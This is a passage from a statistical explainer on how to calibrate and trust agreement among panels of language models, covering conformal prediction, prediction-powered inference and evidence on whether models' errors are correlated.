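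A well-calibrated confidence score isn't necessarily useful. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) applied Platt scaling to the confidence of single models. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.6 percentage points to 1.3. But the scaled confidence contained almost no information about which answers were right. Its Brier score was 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every answer.

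### Easy and hard questions in the same group

The 600 questions with unanimous answers in the example may differ in difficulty. For example, experts might have rated 500 of them as easy and 100 as hard.

| Unanimous answers | Questions | Right | Share right | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 485 | 97% | 95–98% |
| Hard | 100 | 67 | 67% | 57–75% |
| All | 600 | 552 | 92% | 90–94% |

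The pooled interval contains neither the rate for easy questions nor the rate for hard ones. Hard questions are a sixth of the unanimous group but account for 33 of its 48 errors. The 92% applies only to that mixture, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions it would be 82%. A larger calibration set with the same mixture would narrow the interval around 92% but would not make it more suitable for a hard question.

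Fitting a curve that uses difficulty as well as agreement corrects this, and in the example it lowers the Brier score from 0.127 to 0.119. The questions must be rated for difficulty before they are answered, and it must be possible to rate the target claims the same way. Rating a question as hard because the models got it wrong wouldn't work, since nobody could do the same for an open question. Experts' ratings of predictability worked well in SciPredict and would be suitable here.

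If experts rated the solvent claim as hard, five matching votes would give it a 67% probability of being correct instead of 92%. Even 67% would be too high if the claim were harder than the hard questions in the calibration set.

### Why small panels overstate agreement

Suppose that models in general are evenly split on a question, so that each one chosen for a panel is equally likely to answer yes or no. Five models can't divide evenly. They split 5–0 one time in 16, 4–1 five times in 16 and 3–2 ten times in 16. The average share of the more common answer is therefore

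(1 × 100% + 5 × 80% + 10 × 60%) / 16 = 69%,

although the true share is 50%. The overstatement arises because the votes themselves determine which answer counts as the consensus, so whichever answer got lucky wins.

Khanbayov and Kurban prove that when answers are drawn independently from one set of probabilities, the share of draws giving the most common answer is, on average, higher than the true top share, unless every draw gives the same answer. If the true shares are 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, two draws overstate the top share by 17 points on average, and eight draws by 4 points. The proof applies directly to repeated answers from one model, but it extends to a panel only if the members are like a random sample from a larger population of models.

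They also offer an alternative without this bias, the share of model pairs that agree. Five models form ten pairs. All ten agree in a 5–0 vote, six in a 4–1 vote and four in a 3–2 vote. For the evenly split question, this share averages 50%, which is the true chance that two randomly chosen models agree.

For a panel of five on yes/no questions, both measures give the same calibrated probabilities, because each possible vote has its own value on either scale. The fitted curve also corrects the overstatement, since the calibration votes contain it too, but this correction fails if the panel changes size. On 1,000 questions where each model is equally likely to answer yes or no, three models would be unanimous about 250 times, five models about 63 times and nine models about 4 times. Someone who fits a curve to five models and then asks only three will trust their unanimous answers too much.

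### How many questions it takes to prove reliability

It takes many cases to show that an error rate is very low. If unanimous answers are wrong with probability e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 1%, this chance falls below 5% at n = 299. It therefore takes about 300 cases without a single error to say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to say that it is below 0.1%.

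A panel that is unanimous on 60% of questions needs about 500 resolved questions to supply 300 unanimous ones. Its true error rate must also be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing. If that rate is 0.5%, the panel has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 unanimous cases without an error. A single error raises the requirement from about 300 unanimous cases to about 475.

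Even the results on MATH-500 don't meet this standard. The panel in *LLMs as a Jury* was right on 423 of its 425 unanimous answers, so we can be 95% confident only that the error rate for such answers is below about 1.5%.

The same paper suggests that a few hundred labelled problems are enough to describe a panel. That is reasonable for average accuracy, which the paper's formula predicted to within about 1.4 points with 500 problems, but less so for the accuracy of unanimous answers in a hard subject. On GPQA, the grader marked 20 of the 26 unanimous answers right, which gives a 95% interval for their accuracy of 58% to 89%.

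### Which models agree

An agreement level leaves out which models are in the majority. In the example, four-to-one votes were right 76% of the time. Suppose the strongest model dissented on 100 of those 250 questions, and the majority was right on 58 of them. On the other 150, the majority was right on 132. A four-to-one majority would then be right 58% of the time when the strongest model dissented and 88% of the time when it didn't.

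A program can learn such patterns from resolved questions, much as logistic regression learned weights for forecasts, but it needs more data. Five models can divide over a yes/no question in 16 ways, and ten of these are 3–2 splits. The 150 questions with a 3–2 split would therefore average only 15 for each of those ten ways.

In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained several such programs on answers from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The inputs included how similar the answers were, which ones formed clusters, how confident each model was and how accurate it had been before. The best program treated the answers as a network in which similar answers were linked. Averaged over four benchmarks, it chose the right answer 60.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. Its Brier score was about 10% better than the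 best single model's. In a simpler version of the program, removing the similarity and cluster information lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, more than removing any other group of inputs did.

This is weak evidence that it helps to know which models agree. Kallem didn't compare the learned probabilities with a plain curve fitted to the number of votes, so the gain in Brier score may come from calibration alone. The case studies are also hard to believe. In one, the two models that answer truthfully form a smaller cluster than the models that repeat a myth, which is impossible with a panel of three.

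Studies of disagreement between models provide better evidence. They usually measure the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance is 0.5 if the scores are uninformative and 1 if they are perfect.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of judging a model's answers, each using ten answers. The first measures how similar ten answers from that model are to one another. The second takes two answers from each of five models and measures how similar the first model's answers are to the whole group's. The second method ranked answers better on average on all the main benchmarks, with gains of up to 0.15. On a set of short factual questions, it raised the ranking score from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53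 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was most useful for answers that a model repeated consistently, because other models tended to disagree with the wrong ones. The gains were small on tasks with many acceptable answers, where two models can differ and both be right.

*LLMs as a Jury* reports the opposite result on the 30 problems of AIME-2024, where agreement in the more accurate mixed panels was 0.10 to 0.13 worse than self-consistency at separating right decisions from wrong ones. But that test evaluated each method on its own decisions, while Hamidieh and colleagues evaluated both methods on the same model's answers, so both results can be true.

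A second model can also judge an answer without producing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model read another's answer and measured its perplexity. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this scored 0.73 on the ranking measure, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the first model's own uncertainty. But simply checking whether the two models gave the same answer did at least as well. For pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate, the results were:

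| Benchmark | Second model's perplexity | Same answer or not |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 0.679 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA, without one | 0.761 | 0.789 |
| GSM8K | 0.623 | 0.898 |

The perplexity method takes less compute, but the compute needed for another answer is trivial when judging a claim that matters. The high figure on GSM8K is partly due to the strength of the second model, which in some pairs solved 90% of the problems, so its answer was almost as good as an answer key. Perplexity could mislead when both models had similar gaps in their knowledge. For one pair on TriviaQA, it scored 0.42, which is worse than chance.

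A confidence score can rank answers well and still give them the wrong probabilities. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested models on whether one variable directly causes another. Among small models, agreement across the panel ranked the answers better than the other confidence scores, but it didn't guarantee calibrated confidence in a particular answer. A learned score therefore still needs a fitted curve and a held-out test. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) trains a program directly on whether the panel's most common answer was right, and gives it information about which models tend to fail together.

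### Answering only when agreement is high

People who use a panel can accept its answer when agreement is high and otherwise abstain or ask an expert. Coverage is the share of questions for which they accept an answer, and selective risk, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines it, is the average loss on those questions. If every error counts equally, that is the error rate. The 1,000-question example offers four rules:

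| Accept the answer if | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 17.4% |
| At least four models agree | 85% | 12.7% |
| All five agree | 60% | 8.0% |
| All five agree and the question is easy | 50% | 3.0% |

Whether to accept an answer depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with asking an expert. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow (1970), who worked out when a classifier should refuse to decide. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as asking an expert, an answer is worth accepting only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. The pooled curve gives every unanimous answer an 8% chance of error, so all of them would be accepted. Once difficulty is known, the 100 unanimous answers to hard questions would go to an expert instead, because their chance of error is 33%.

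An average error rate can make a loose acceptance rule look better than it is. Accepting four-to-one votes as well as unanimous ones raises the error rate from 8.0% to 12.7%, but 24% of the added answers are wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury*, requiring three of four votes instead of all four raised coverage from 85% to 94% on MATH-500 and from 48% to 78% on MMLU-Pro. By the same calculation, the added answers were right about 89% of the time on MATH-500 but only about 33% on MMLU-Pro.

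Two methods should be compared at the same coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends, because almost any method can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. Adding members to a panel that must be unanimous also lowers coverage, and it may not improve accuracy. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) tested groups of classifiers that answered only when all members agreed. Larger groups answered fewer cases, and their effect on accuracy varied.

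Another option is to start with a small panel and add models only when its models disagree. *LLMs as a Jury* asked two models first and consulted all four if the two disagreed. This matched the full panel's 95.6% accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four. On GPQA the first two models disagreed 70% of the time, so most questions still went to all four. Answers accepted after two votes need their own calibration curve, because two models agree by chance more often than four do.

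Whoever sets the threshold should choose it on one set of resolved questions and measure its error rate on another. Picking the best of many thresholds and reporting its error rate on the same questions makes that rate look too low. Some methods for choosing a threshold come with formal guarantees, but those guarantees also depend on new questions resembling the calibration set.

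## Correcting consensus labels with a small set of true answers

A panel can label thousands of claims in the time a person needs to check a few. Some researchers use such labels in place of true ones. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), for example, uses the majority vote of eleven language models to approximate the correct labels for a collection of texts. But if the consensus labels more false claims as true than true claims as false, the count of true claims will be too high, however many claims the panel labels. A small set of true answers can correct this error.

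### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Applied to a panel, it requires consensus labels on a large set of N claims, and both consensus labels and true answers on a smaller set of n claims from the same source. Let f be the consensus label, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and let Y be the correct label. Then

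estimated share of true claims = (mean of f on the N claims) − (mean of f − Y on the n checked claims).

In the second mean, a wrongly accepted claim counts as +1, a wrongly rejected claim as −1, and a correct label as 0. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N).

Suppose the consensus labels 80% of 10,000 claims true. People then check 200 more claims, drawn at random from the same source. The consensus wrongly labels 24 of them (12%) true and 8 (4%) false, so it overstates the share of true claims in this sample by 12 − 4 = 8 points. The corrected estimate for the 10,000 claims is 80 − 8 = 72%.

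The variance of f − Y is 0.12 + 0.04 − 0.08² = 0.1536, and the variance of f is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.1536/200 + 0.16/10,000), or 5.5 points. If 144 of the 200 checked claims were true, the checked claims alone would also give an estimate of 72%, with a margin of 6.2 points. Adding the 10,000 consensus labels therefore reduces the margin by less than a point, about as much as checking another 57 claims would.

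A more accurate panel reduces the margin far more. If the consensus wrongly accepts 3% and wrongly rejects 1%, the estimate is 78% with a margin of 2.9 points, compared with 5.7 from the checked claims alone. Matching that margin without the panel would take about 800 checked claims.

A bad panel can make the estimate less precise than the checked claims alone would. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight λ that determines how much the consensus labels count:

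estimate = (mean of Y on the n claims) + λ × (mean of f on the N claims − mean of f on the n claims).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the panel. The margin is smallest when

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)],

which is 0.64 for the panel with errors of 12% and 4%. The table gives margins for that panel, a better one and a worse one, with 200 checked claims each time.

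| Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Estimate | Margin, checked claims alone | Margin, λ = 1 | Margin, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 78% | 5.7 points | 2.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 12% | 4% | 72% | 6.2 points | 5.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 20% | 12% | 72% | 6.2 points | 7.8 points | 6.2 points |

In large samples, the tuned version does at least as well as using the checked claims alone, but in small samples it can do slightly worse because researchers have to estimate λ from the same few claims.

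The savings in real research have varied widely. In six comparisons, Angelopoulos and colleagues counted how many true labels they needed to reach a given conclusion with and without a model's predictions. Using predictions reduced the number by between 15% and 60%. For instance, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with a computer-vision model's predictions and 449 without them. When they treated the predictions as true labels, the resulting confidence interval missed the true value in every application.

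This method corrects an average but does not show whether any particular claim is true. In the main example, 24 of the 160 checked claims that the consensus accepted were false. About 15% of the accepted claims among the other 10,000 are probably false too, but the correction does not identify which ones.

### Which claims people check

The checked claims must be a random subset. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) state formally that, for AI judges, whether a person checks an item must not depend on the judge's label or the true answer. If reviewers check only the claims that look doubtful, they will probably find more errors than a random sample would contain, and the correction will be too large for the rest. Reviewers can still check doubtful claims more often if they set in advance the probability of checking each type of claim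 and weight the results accordingly.

The consensus labels must also not depend on the checked answers, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises. An unweighted majority vote by a fixed panel meets this condition. If a program instead learns from the 200 checked claims how much to trust each model, it breaks the condition, because it will make fewer errors on those claims than on new ones.

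Zrnic and Candès (2023) address this problem in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. Applied to the panel, their method would train and test the program by cross-validation, so that every checked claim helps with both training and correction. They find that this gives consistently more precise estimates than reserving some of the labeled data for training alone.

### Reusing a correction on new claims

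Subtracting eight points works only while the share of true claims stays about the same. In the main example, the consensus correctly labels 94% of true claims and 57% of false ones. On a new set in which 40% of the claims are true, it would label about 63.5% as true. Subtracting eight points gives 55.5%, well above the actual 40%.

An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator from medical screening, handles this case. If the panel accepts a share p of the claims, and its rates of accepting true claims and rejecting false ones are q₁ and q₀, then

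share of true claims = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

On the new set this gives the right answer, 40%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction for scores from AI judges. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the same idea to count plankton. They measured a classifier's error rates on images from 2013 and used those rates to correct its count for 2014, when plankton made up a different share of the images. The corrected interval contained the count from hand labels.

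The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise. Chen and colleagues prove that subtracting the average error gives a smaller variance in large samples from a single source. On the original 10,000 claims, the Rogan-Gladen margin would be 8.9 points, which is wider than the margin from ignoring the panel.

The correction also fails, sometimes severely, if the error rates change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges grade answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But when the same error rates were used to correct both models' scores, Gemma came out 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

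The two judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Youden's index, q₁ + q₀ − 1, is 0 for a judge whose verdicts contain no information and 1 for a perfect judge. The judges scored 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's. The correction divides by this index, so a low value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

Fiedler recommends comparing the index across models before applying a shared correction. This comparison would have given a warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in the index included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, but the shared correction put Gemma 9 and 6 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. A shared correction can therefore be misleading even when a test on the calibration set finds no difference in reliability.

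In biology, the tuned method with separate checked answers for each model got the direction of the gap right but estimated its size at 13 to 15 points, when the true gap was 4.8. Three of the four intervals were too high to include the true value. All four came from the same questions, so one unlucky split into checked and unchecked questions might explain the misses. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also uses the tuned method to reduce the number of labels people must supply.

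### A set of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction applies to individual questions rather than totals. It gives each new question a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The "split" version uses a calibration set of questions that were not used to build the panel. Suppose ten models have answered 99 open-ended questions whose correct answers have since become known, and the target probability is 90%.

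1. Rank the panel's answers to each question by number of votes. The question's score is the position of the right answer in this ranking.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. In general, for n questions and an allowed error rate α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new question, include every answer down to that position in the ranking.

If the right answer was the panel's most common answer on 80 questions, its second most common on 14 and its third most common on 3, and no model gave it on the other 2, the 90th-lowest score is 2. The prediction set for a new question then contains the panel's two most common answers.

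The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new question is exchangeable with the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The argument does not require the models to be accurate or their errors to be independent. If a panel has many shared errors, the guarantee still holds, but the prediction sets are larger.

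*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies this procedure to one model that answers each question ten times, so the votes measure the model's self-consistency. The result is a "reliability level", the highest target probability at which the most frequent answer would be enough by itself. This level equals the number of calibration questions on which the most frequent answer was right, divided by n + 1. In the example it would be 80/100, or 80%.

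The reliability level is therefore almost the same as ordinary accuracy, and it describes a whole set of questions. Mouzouni notes that this estimate can be too high 40% to 47% of the time, and so also reports a 95% lower bound. GPT-4.1 had a level of 94.6% on GSM8K, with a lower bound of 92.9%. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 82 calibration problems, the figures were 69.9% and 61.4%. The highest level, 96.8% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is less trustworthy because GPT-4.1 graded its own answers without a reference.

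A prediction set cannot include an answer that the model never gave. Mouzouni handles this by adding "none of these" to the end of each ranking. On MMLU, with a 90% target, GPT-4.1's sets contained the right answer only 83.8% of the time. The success rate rises to 98.0% if including "none of these" counts as a success when the model never gave the right answer. But 88.6% of the sets included "none of these", including the sets for every question on which all ten answers matched, so it did little to identify the questions the model had got wrong.

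The same procedure can filter the factual claims in a long answer. Suppose a panel votes on every claim in 99 reports, and people establish which claims are false. Each report's score is the highest support any of its false claims received. If the 90th-lowest score is 80%, then deleting every claim with support of 80% or less should leave at least 90% of new reports with no false claims. If ten or more of the 99 reports contain a false claim that the whole panel supported, the threshold becomes 100% and the filter deletes everything, so filtering by agreement works only if unanimous errors are rare.

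### Coverage on average and on hard questions

Coverage is the share of questions whose prediction set contains the right answer. The guarantee applies to average coverage, so coverage can still be poor on the questions that matter most. The earlier example of five models and 1,000 yes/no questions shows how. Here, the score is the number of models that voted against the right answer, and the target is 95% coverage.

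| Models against the right answer | Questions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 552 | 552 |
| 1 | 190 | 742 |
| 2 | 84 | 826 |
| 3 | 66 | 892 |
| 4 | 60 | 952 |
| 5 | 48 | 1,000 |

The rule picks the 951st score, which is 4, so a prediction set includes every answer that got at least one vote. The set contains one answer when the panel is unanimous and both "yes" and "no" when it splits.

Average coverage is 95.2%, as promised. But the sets for the 400 split questions include every possible answer, so they can't be wrong. The other 600 sets are right 92% of the time, and the 100 of those for questions that experts rated as hard are right only 67% of the time. Someone who read "95% guaranteed" next to a unanimous answer to a hard question would be badly misled.

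Calibrating each group separately solves this, again using only votes and ratings available before the answer is known. Among the 500 easy unanimous questions, a 95% target requires 476 right answers. The panel had 485, so its single answer is enough. Among the 100 hard ones, the target requires 96 but the panel had 67, so the set must include both answers. If experts rated the solvent claim as hard, its prediction set would be "true or false", despite five matching votes.

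Each group needs at least 19 resolved questions of its own before a panel can get a one-answer set at the 95% level, even if the panel has a perfect record. Mouzouni points out that a guarantee for each individual question is impossible without further assumptions, so dividing the questions into ever smaller groups cannot produce a guarantee for a single claim.

Coverage also depends on which questions happen to be in the calibration set, and the guarantee holds only on average over all the sets that researchers might have drawn. With 50 calibration questions and a 90% target, there is about an 11% chance that coverage on future questions will be below 85%.

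### When questions are exchangeable

Questions are exchangeable if every ordering of them, together with their answers and the panel's votes, is equally probable. Questions drawn independently from one source are exchangeable. So are questions drawn at random from a fixed pool without replacement, although these are not independent, because each draw changes what is left. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker assumption than independence, but it still fails if the panel tends to err more or less often on questions like the new one than on the calibration questions.

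Exchangeability holds within one shuffled collection, but Mouzouni lists common ways it can fail. A benchmark's creators may have hand-picked difficult items, a company may update the model after calibration, or an adversary may choose new questions after seeing the calibration set.

Small departures do limited damage. Let d be the total variation distance between the calibration questions and the new ones, the largest difference in the probability that the two sources give to any event. Coverage is then at least

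1 − α − d.

With a 90% target, coverage cannot fall below 85% at a distance of 0.05, or below 40% at a distance of 0.5. Beyond 0.9, the formula guarantees nothing. The distance depends on the right answers as well as the questions, so measuring all of it requires true answers from the new source.

An analyst can instead assume a limit on how much more common errors are in unanimous answers about the target claims than in those from the calibration set. In the 1,000-question example, 8% of unanimous answers were wrong. If the error rate is at most three times as high for the target claims, at most 24% of unanimous answers about them are wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly uses constraints on AI judges' error rates to estimate performance. Setting a limit makes the assumption explicit, but the analyst cannot tell from the calibration set whether the right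 multiple is three or ten.

### Weighting for a different mix of questions

Sometimes researchers know how the new questions differ. They can then give each calibration question a weight equal to

(share of its type among the target claims) / (share of its type in the calibration set).

Among the 600 unanimous questions, five-sixths were easy and one-sixth hard. Suppose nine-tenths of the target claims with unanimous votes are hard. Each hard question gets a weight of 0.9/(1/6) = 5.4, and each easy one a weight of 0.1/(5/6) = 0.12. The weighted share of right answers is

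(0.12 × 485 + 5.4 × 67) / (0.12 × 500 + 5.4 × 100) = 70%,

compared with 92% before weighting.

The weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 100 questions now have most of the weight. The effective sample size is about 123 questions instead of 600, by a standard formula that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Mouzouni credits to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), uses the same ratios to weight the scores. It sorts the scores and sets the cutoff at 90% of the total weight, rather than 90% of the number of scores. The new question also has a weight, which the method places at the worst possible score. If questions of that type are rare in the calibration set, this weight is large and the prediction set grows.

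Angelopoulos and colleagues also adapted their correction to known differences in mix between the checked sample and the target population. They tested it on US census data, estimating the relationship between age and income in a population whose ratio of men to women differed from the checked sample's. The corrected interval contained the true value. But the researchers had created the difference themselves, so they knew the weights exactly. For a real collection of target claims, someone has to estimate the weights.

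Weighting also assumes that the panel is equally reliable on questions of the same type wherever they come from. In the example, it must be right on 67% of the hard unanimous questions in both the calibration set and the target claims. If it is right on only 40% of the hard target claims, the true figure is about 46%, far below the weighted estimate of 70%. Weighting can't correct this error because it changes only how much each calibration question counts.

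### Kinds of question with no resolved examples

Weighting cannot make up for a type of question that never occurs in the calibration set, because the weight for that type would have a denominator of zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues rule this case out in their mathematics by requiring that every type found among the target claims could also occur in the checked data.

Suppose 20% of the target claims concern effects that take decades to appear, and no claim of that type has resolved. If the panel is right on 90% of the other claims, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72% (if it is wrong on every long-term claim) to 92% (if it is right on all of them). Its accuracy on the long-term claims alone could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. More calibration questions of the types that have resolved would make the 90% estimate more precise but would leave both ranges almost as wide.

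Weighted conformal prediction is equally unhelpful. As a type becomes rarer in the calibration set, the new question's own weight grows until it outweighs all the others. The prediction set then has to include every possible answer, which for the solvent claim means both "true" and "false".

A poor choice of question types can hide the gap. If researchers define types by subject alone, the solvent claim belongs to toxicology, which has plenty of resolved questions, and it gets an ordinary weight. If they also account for length of exposure and whether the subjects are human, the claim may have no resolved counterpart. The software will calculate a narrow interval from the first set of types and give no warning, so someone who knows the field has to decide which differences between questions could affect the panel's errors.

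## Whether models fail together on hard questions, and whether measured reliability carries over

A claim can belong to a familiar subject and still be much harder than any calibration question. Whether a panel's measured reliability then carries over depends on how its models fail. The statement that AI models "fail together on hard questions" can mean any of three things:

- They are wrong more often on hard questions.
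- They are wrong together on hard questions more often than their accuracy on those questions implies.
- When they are wrong on hard questions, their wrong answers match more often.

Few people doubt that models make more mistakes on hard questions. The evidence that these mistakes are also more correlated, or more alike, than mistakes on easy questions is weaker than it looks, because many studies pool questions of different difficulty.

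### Correlation created by pooling

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones. Each is wrong on 5% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Both are then wrong on 0.25% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, or 18.1% of all 2,000. Each model's overall error rate is 32.5%, so if their errors were independent across the pooled questions, both would be wrong on only 32.5% × 32.5%, or 10.6%. The pooled error correlation is 0.34, even though the errors are uncorrelated within each group.

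The distinction matters because lower accuracy and higher correlation reduce the reliability of agreement by different amounts. The table shows how often two equally accurate models are right when they agree on a yes/no question, assuming their error rates are the same for true and false claims.

| Accuracy of each model | No error correlation | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
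| 90% | 99% | 96% | 94% |
| 60% | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| 40% | 31% | 35% | 37% |

When accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, matching votes become about 30 points less reliable. Raising the correlation between the models' errors from zero to 0.5 lowers reliability by only five or six points at those accuracies, and raises it slightly at 40% accuracy. A calibration curve can therefore fail badly on harder questions even if the models' errors are no more correlated on those questions.

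Correlation matters more in larger panels. Nine models that are each right 60% of the time would be right on 97% of their unanimous votes if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3 and followed the beta model described earlier, the figure would be 77%.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used data from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and from Stanford's HELM evaluation project, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. Averaged over pairs of models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time on Hugging Face, where random choices would match 12.7% of the time, and 60% of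 the time on HELM, where random choices would match 33% of the time.

Some pairs of models matched much more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

The errors of more accurate models matched more often. On HELM, the errors of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than those of an average pair, other things being equal. On Hugging Face, the difference was five points. But two models there that were each one standard deviation less accurate than average matched about as often as an average pair, and pairs of unequal accuracy matched less often. Part of the Hugging Face result may therefore come from pairing models of similar accuracy.

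Mistakes in the answer key could also produce this pattern. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions and both models answer those questions correctly. Their answers are then counted as matching errors. Suppose also that when both models are really wrong, their answers match a third of the time. If the key marks both models wrong on 40% of all questions, the measured match rate is 38%. If it marks both wrong on only 10%, the rate is 53%, because the key's mistakes make up a larger share of the counted errors. Better models would therefore seem to make more similar errors even if their real errors matched no more often.

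Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if they answered independently and their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on 80% of ten-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/9, or 64.4%. If they agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.30. Goel and colleagues used the probabilities that models gave to every option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a strong one.

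Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The trend was steeper for models trained to follow instructions than for base models, which have not had this training. They suggest this may be because developers use similar instruction data.

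Both studies compare weaker and stronger models within one collection. They don't follow the same companies' models from year to year, so they can't show whether errors are becoming more alike, or how quickly. Their chance levels also don't account for some questions being harder than others.

### How much of the similarity is just difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards to allow for question difficulty. Their statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty from the record of right and wrong answers, then predicts how likely each AI model is to get each question right. After this adjustment, the correlations between AI models were much smaller, and some became slightly negative.

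This doesn't prove that the models err independently, because the difficulty estimates came from the same models' answers. If every model in the data has learned the same myth, a question about it looks hard, and the statistical model attributes the shared error to difficulty.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 40 random forest classifiers that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. When they analysed only these classifiers, the errors seemed almost uncorrelated. As they added other kinds of classifier, a clear correlation appeared among the original 40, because the others got some of the "hard" cases right. They found the same pattern when they analysed OpenAI's models alone and then with other companies' models. They also proved that a statistical model that allows enough hidden properties can make any pattern of joint failure look independent.

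Their conclusions differ between the leaderboards. On Hugging Face, the models clustered more by developer and model family than by subject specialism, so some of the correlation is probably real. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models erred independently or were too similar to one another for the method to work.

A measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models avoids this circularity. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral towards another. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and their disagreement served as the measure of difficulty. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Shuffling each model's errors among pairs of similar difficulty kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other dependence, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

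When difficulty is measured by human disagreement, it explains little of the correlation. But the questions people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for models. On the BrainBench neuroscience test, the correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for human experts was only 0.15. Human disagreement therefore probably understates how much of the joint failure is due to difficulty, while estimates of difficulty from the models' own answers overstate it.

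Few results directly address whether error correlation rises with difficulty, and they don't agree. Goel and colleagues sorted questions by the share of models that answered them correctly and found almost the same similarity at every level, with a slight increase on the hardest. Since their measure counts both joint failure and matching wrong answers, neither seems to rise much. In the sentence experiment, the correlation was about 0.30 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, compared with 0.39 overall, but pooling inflates the overall figure. Chen, however, found that the errors of 15 models were less correlated on harder questions, at 0.38 on MMLU-Pro compared with 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks.

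The best-supported conclusion is that models are wrong much more often on hard questions, and that their mistakes there are perhaps slightly more alike. This conclusion applies to benchmark questions, where someone knows the answer and some models usually find it. A question like the solvent claim, on which even the experts lack the decisive evidence, may be too different for the conclusion to hold.

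### How many votes a panel is worth

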